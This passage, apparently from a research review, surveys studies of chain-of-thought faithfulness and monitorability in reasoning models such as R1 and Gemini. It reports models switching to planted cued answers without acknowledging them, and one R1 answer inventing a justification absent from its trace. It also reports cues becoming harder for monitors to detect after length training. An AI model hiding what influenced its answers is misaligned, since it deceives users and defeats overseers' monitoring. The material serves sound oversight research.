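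The study's results are mixed on whether faithfulness rises with length. R1 wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as V3 on six of the cues. On the seventh, "Are you sure?", it wrote less than half as much as V3 and never acknowledged the cue. This fits a link between length and faithfulness, though it rests on few cases because R1 rarely changed its answer in response to the question. But R1's second-longest responses came with the inserted answer, which it acknowledged only 6.4% of the time. Gemini wrote a median of 8,184 characters with that cue, more than any model wrote with any other cue, and never acknowledged it.

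A better test of length compares responses to the same question. Chua and Evans sampled ten responses per question and looked for pairs that reached the same answer, where one response acknowledged the cue and the other didn't. The unfaithful response was the shorter one in 73% of pairs for R1 (±14 points), 69% for Gemini and 82% for QwQ. Penalising length during training could therefore favour responses that don't acknowledge the cue.

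Long responses can also contain false acknowledgements. Only 24.3% of the Gemini responses that credited the professor had switched answers because of that cue. For R1, whose responses were less than half as long, the figure was 63.0%. A model that lists every consideration will name the real one more often, but it will also credit some that made no difference. However, 88.4% of Gemini's acknowledgements of the black squares were genuine, so a high rate of false acknowledgements isn't inevitable in long responses.

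Chua and Evans suspect that the gap between R1 and V3 comes from training. Developers usually tune ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response. The reward model has no information showing that the cue changed the answer, so it may give a lower score to a response that mentions the cue's influence. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the scorer, it usually preferred the response that left the cue out. R1's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the trace contained. The evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the reward models that developers used. If they are right, R1's faithfulness and the length of its reasoning are both by-products of its training, and neither need cause the other.

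### Longer traces that leave out the cue

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which added six kinds of cue to questions from MMLU and GPQA, found the opposite relationship between length and faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests R1 acknowledged the cues that influenced it 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time, and that the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones. The most likely explanation is that a model needs more words to justify an option it would not otherwise have chosen.

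Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions from the same two sets and the same six categories of cue. The models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace had relied on the cue. R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model from December 2025, in 89.9%. The study included none of the distilled R1 models. The rate varied about as much with the kind of cue as with the model. Across all models, it was 35.5% when the cue claimed that the model had given that answer before and 79.4% when the cue presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

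Models with longer traces were not consistently more or less faithful. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged the cue 56.9% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the second-shortest, with a median of 951 tokens, and acknowledged it 84.9% of the time. The three models with the longest traces averaged 68.7%, and the three with the shortest averaged 65.9%. But the models differ in many ways besides trace length, so this comparison can't show whether a given model is more faithful when it reasons for longer.

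A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the trace and final answer of each response from the same 12 models separately for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "grader". Among 10,506 responses that followed a cue, 55.4% contained such words in the trace but not in the answer.

| Where the cue's keywords appeared | Share of responses | Median reasoning tokens |
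|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% | 4,832 |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 4,276 |
| Neither | 11.8% | 4,348 |
| Answer only | 0.5% | not given |

Young found no practically meaningful link between the length of a trace and whether the answer left out the cue. Between the first two groups, a random trace from one would be longer than a random trace from the other about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Comparing the two groups within each model showed no significant difference either.

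That comparison concerns what the answer leaves out. The relevant group for checking the Anthropic finding is the responses with no keyword in the trace. Their median length falls between those of the other two groups, so unfaithful traces were not noticeably longer here. However, about 6.5% of responses hit an output limit, and these were more likely to have the keywords only in the trace, perhaps because the limit cut off the answer.

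R1's answers were among the more open about cues. The trace mentioned a cue that the answer left out in only 23.7% of R1's cases, compared with 93.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of R1's answers still invented a justification. On one medical question, its trace noted a good reason for option B, that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. Its answer then argued for the cued option, D, by claiming that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, a mechanism the trace never mentioned.

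### Why the studies disagree

The rates of 39%, 59% and 75% for R1 measure different things. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 responses. R1 scored 91.6% with a list of text patterns, 94.8% when three language models also judged the responses that matched no pattern, and 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The patterns detect any mention of the cue, while Sonnet checked for signs that the answer depended on it. With the professor cue, the pattern-based pipeline counted 883 responses as faithful that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted only two as faithful that the pipeline rejected. Changing the classifier also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among the 12 models.

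Classifiers can also create or hide a link between length and faithfulness. A keyword search favours long traces, as counting signs of abandonment did, and it also picks up passages that merely restate the question. The three-model panel is biased against long traces because it read only the first 4,000 characters of each one, roughly 1,000 tokens, and would miss an acknowledgement that came later.

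Young's cues were also worded more explicitly than Anthropic's, which may have made them easier to mention. The two studies may also have used different versions of R1.

Even with one classifier and one set of cues, longer traces could be less faithful overall but more faithful among similar cases. Suppose R1 switches to the cued option 100 times. In 50 cases it defers to the professor quickly, writes a short trace and acknowledges the cue 40 times. In the other 50 it builds its own argument for the option, writes a long trace and acknowledges the cue 15 times. Most faithful traces are then short and most unfaithful ones long, as Anthropic found. Yet within either group, longer traces might still be more likely to mention the professor, as Chua and Evans found when they compared responses to the same question. Difficulty complicates the comparison further, since hard questions draw longer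 traces and may also change how a model relies on cues.

### Training models to reason briefly

These comparisons use whatever length the model happened to write. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, instead trained three open reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) to write shorter traces, and tested them before and after this training. They used three kinds of reward on competition mathematics problems. The first cut off each response at a fixed limit and rewarded it only if the answer was still right. The second put a target length in the prompt and penalised any deviation from it. The third rewarded a correct response for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

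They measured two properties of the traces. The first, which they call faithfulness, is how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. For example, the model decides whether a patient has diabetes, and three other language models guess its decision on a similar patient, with and without seeing the trace. If a_no and a_cot are the observers' accuracies without and with the trace, the score is

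$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it provides a third of the possible improvement, and the score is 33%.

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting. When a target length shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70%, the score fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But other models kept their scores with much shorter traces. A fixed limit shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% without lowering the score, and rewarding the shorter attempts shortened them by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

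Most of the loss came from less consistent answers rather than from changes in the traces. If a model gives answer A to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more often than that, however good its explanation. On the diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B based its decisions almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its traces reflected this. After training with a medium target length, the traces still presented glucose as the main factor, but the decisions no longer followed it reliably, and the score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across the 15 settings, changes in the score correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with changes in length (0.46). The correlation with consistency is partly a product of the metric, since consistency limits how high the score can be.

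The second property, monitorability, is closer to the hint test. A monitor reads the trace and decides whether a planted cue changed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues scored monitorability from 0 to 1, combining how often the monitor detects the cue's influence with how often it avoids a false alarm. When the cue was information about the user's views, which a trace can acknowledge in one sentence, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter.

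Misleading cues in 150 medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour one option, were harder to detect after the reasoning traces were heavily shortened. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three trained with a target of 512 tokens, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. Some traces stopped mentioning the cue. Others presented the colleagues' view as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on clinical grounds, which gives a monitor no reason to suspect the cue.

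Absolute trace length didn't predict these losses. Olmo3-7B trained with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with a fixed limit, but it scored 0.49 against Qwen's 0.83. The proportion by which training had shortened a model's traces was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68. The mathematics problems used in training contained no cues, so training didn't penalize a model for no longer mentioning them. This is good evidence that moderate shortening need not make a model less open about what influenced it. The study didn't test the effect of lengthening traces.

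### The "reasoning horizon"

A trace might mention the real reason and still contain a great deal of text that had no effect on the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that such text collects at the end. They introduced an error into one step of a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell:

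$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

M is the margin between the model's scores for the right answer and the best wrong one, scaled so that different models are comparable. If the error cuts the margin from 4 to 1, the result is 75, the percentage drop. A result near zero means the error made almost no difference, and a negative one means it made the model more confident in the right answer.

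Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest average fall the reasoning horizon. They place it at 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that the last 15% to 30% could go. Their own results are less regular than that:

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 8 | step 6 | step 5 | step 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | step 11 | step 11 | step 9 |
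| Logical deduction | 16 | step 16 | step 16 | step 11 |

Only three of these nine peaks fall between 70% and 85% of the chain. On logical deduction, two of the three models peak at the very last step, so their results show no decay. Gemma's confidence on that task rose when the chain contained an error, and Gemma still answered 99% of the questions correctly, so it evidently didn't need the chain.

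None of the three is a reasoning model. DeepSeek-Coder is an ordinary model that DeepSeek built for programming. The three models' chains had 8 to 16 orderly steps, unlike R1's traces. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting the later steps can give ambiguous results, because a small fall at one step may mean either that the model doesn't rely on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

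When a test corrupts reasoning steps, its results can also reflect where the answer is written rather than where the model works it out. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put errors into the final third of arithmetic solutions and had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answer from them. Accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the closing line that stated the answer, the same errors lowered accuracy by 4 points. When the reasoning was right but the closing line was wrong, 7-billion-parameter models, including the distilled R1 Qwen, almost never gave the right answer. A 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. In Ye and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the final number also first appears late in the chain, so their peak may partly reflect where the answer appears.

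If a horizon at 80% held for R1, the last 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token trace would have little effect on the answer. Someone trying to learn why R1 chose an option should then rely mainly on the earlier text. An acknowledgement that appears only near the end might have been added after the choice, though it could still accurately describe what happened earlier.

The best evidence on R1 itself suggests that no fixed fraction applies. *Reasoning Theater* tracks R1-0528's answer through its reasoning traces in three ways. A probe predicts the model's eventual answer from its activations, a prompt forces the model to answer early, and another language model looks for a conclusion in the text so far. On MMLU, where questions mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA, all three started near chance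 and improved together, so the written reasoning reflected the answer as it developed.

Ending the trace once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. The idle part of a trace can therefore be much larger than Ye and colleagues propose, and its size depends on the question and the model. The distilled R1 models reached their MMLU answers later in the trace than R1 did, and the smallest began near chance, so their text followed their answers more closely. By contrast, whether a model refuses is usually settled within the first fifth of a trace.

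When R1 reconsiders in its reasoning, for example by writing "wait", this is some evidence of real uncertainty. In MMLU traces where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, R1 reconsidered or changed course in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in other traces. But these steps didn't reliably fall close to changes in the probe's confidence, so a reader can't use them to find the point at which the answer changed.
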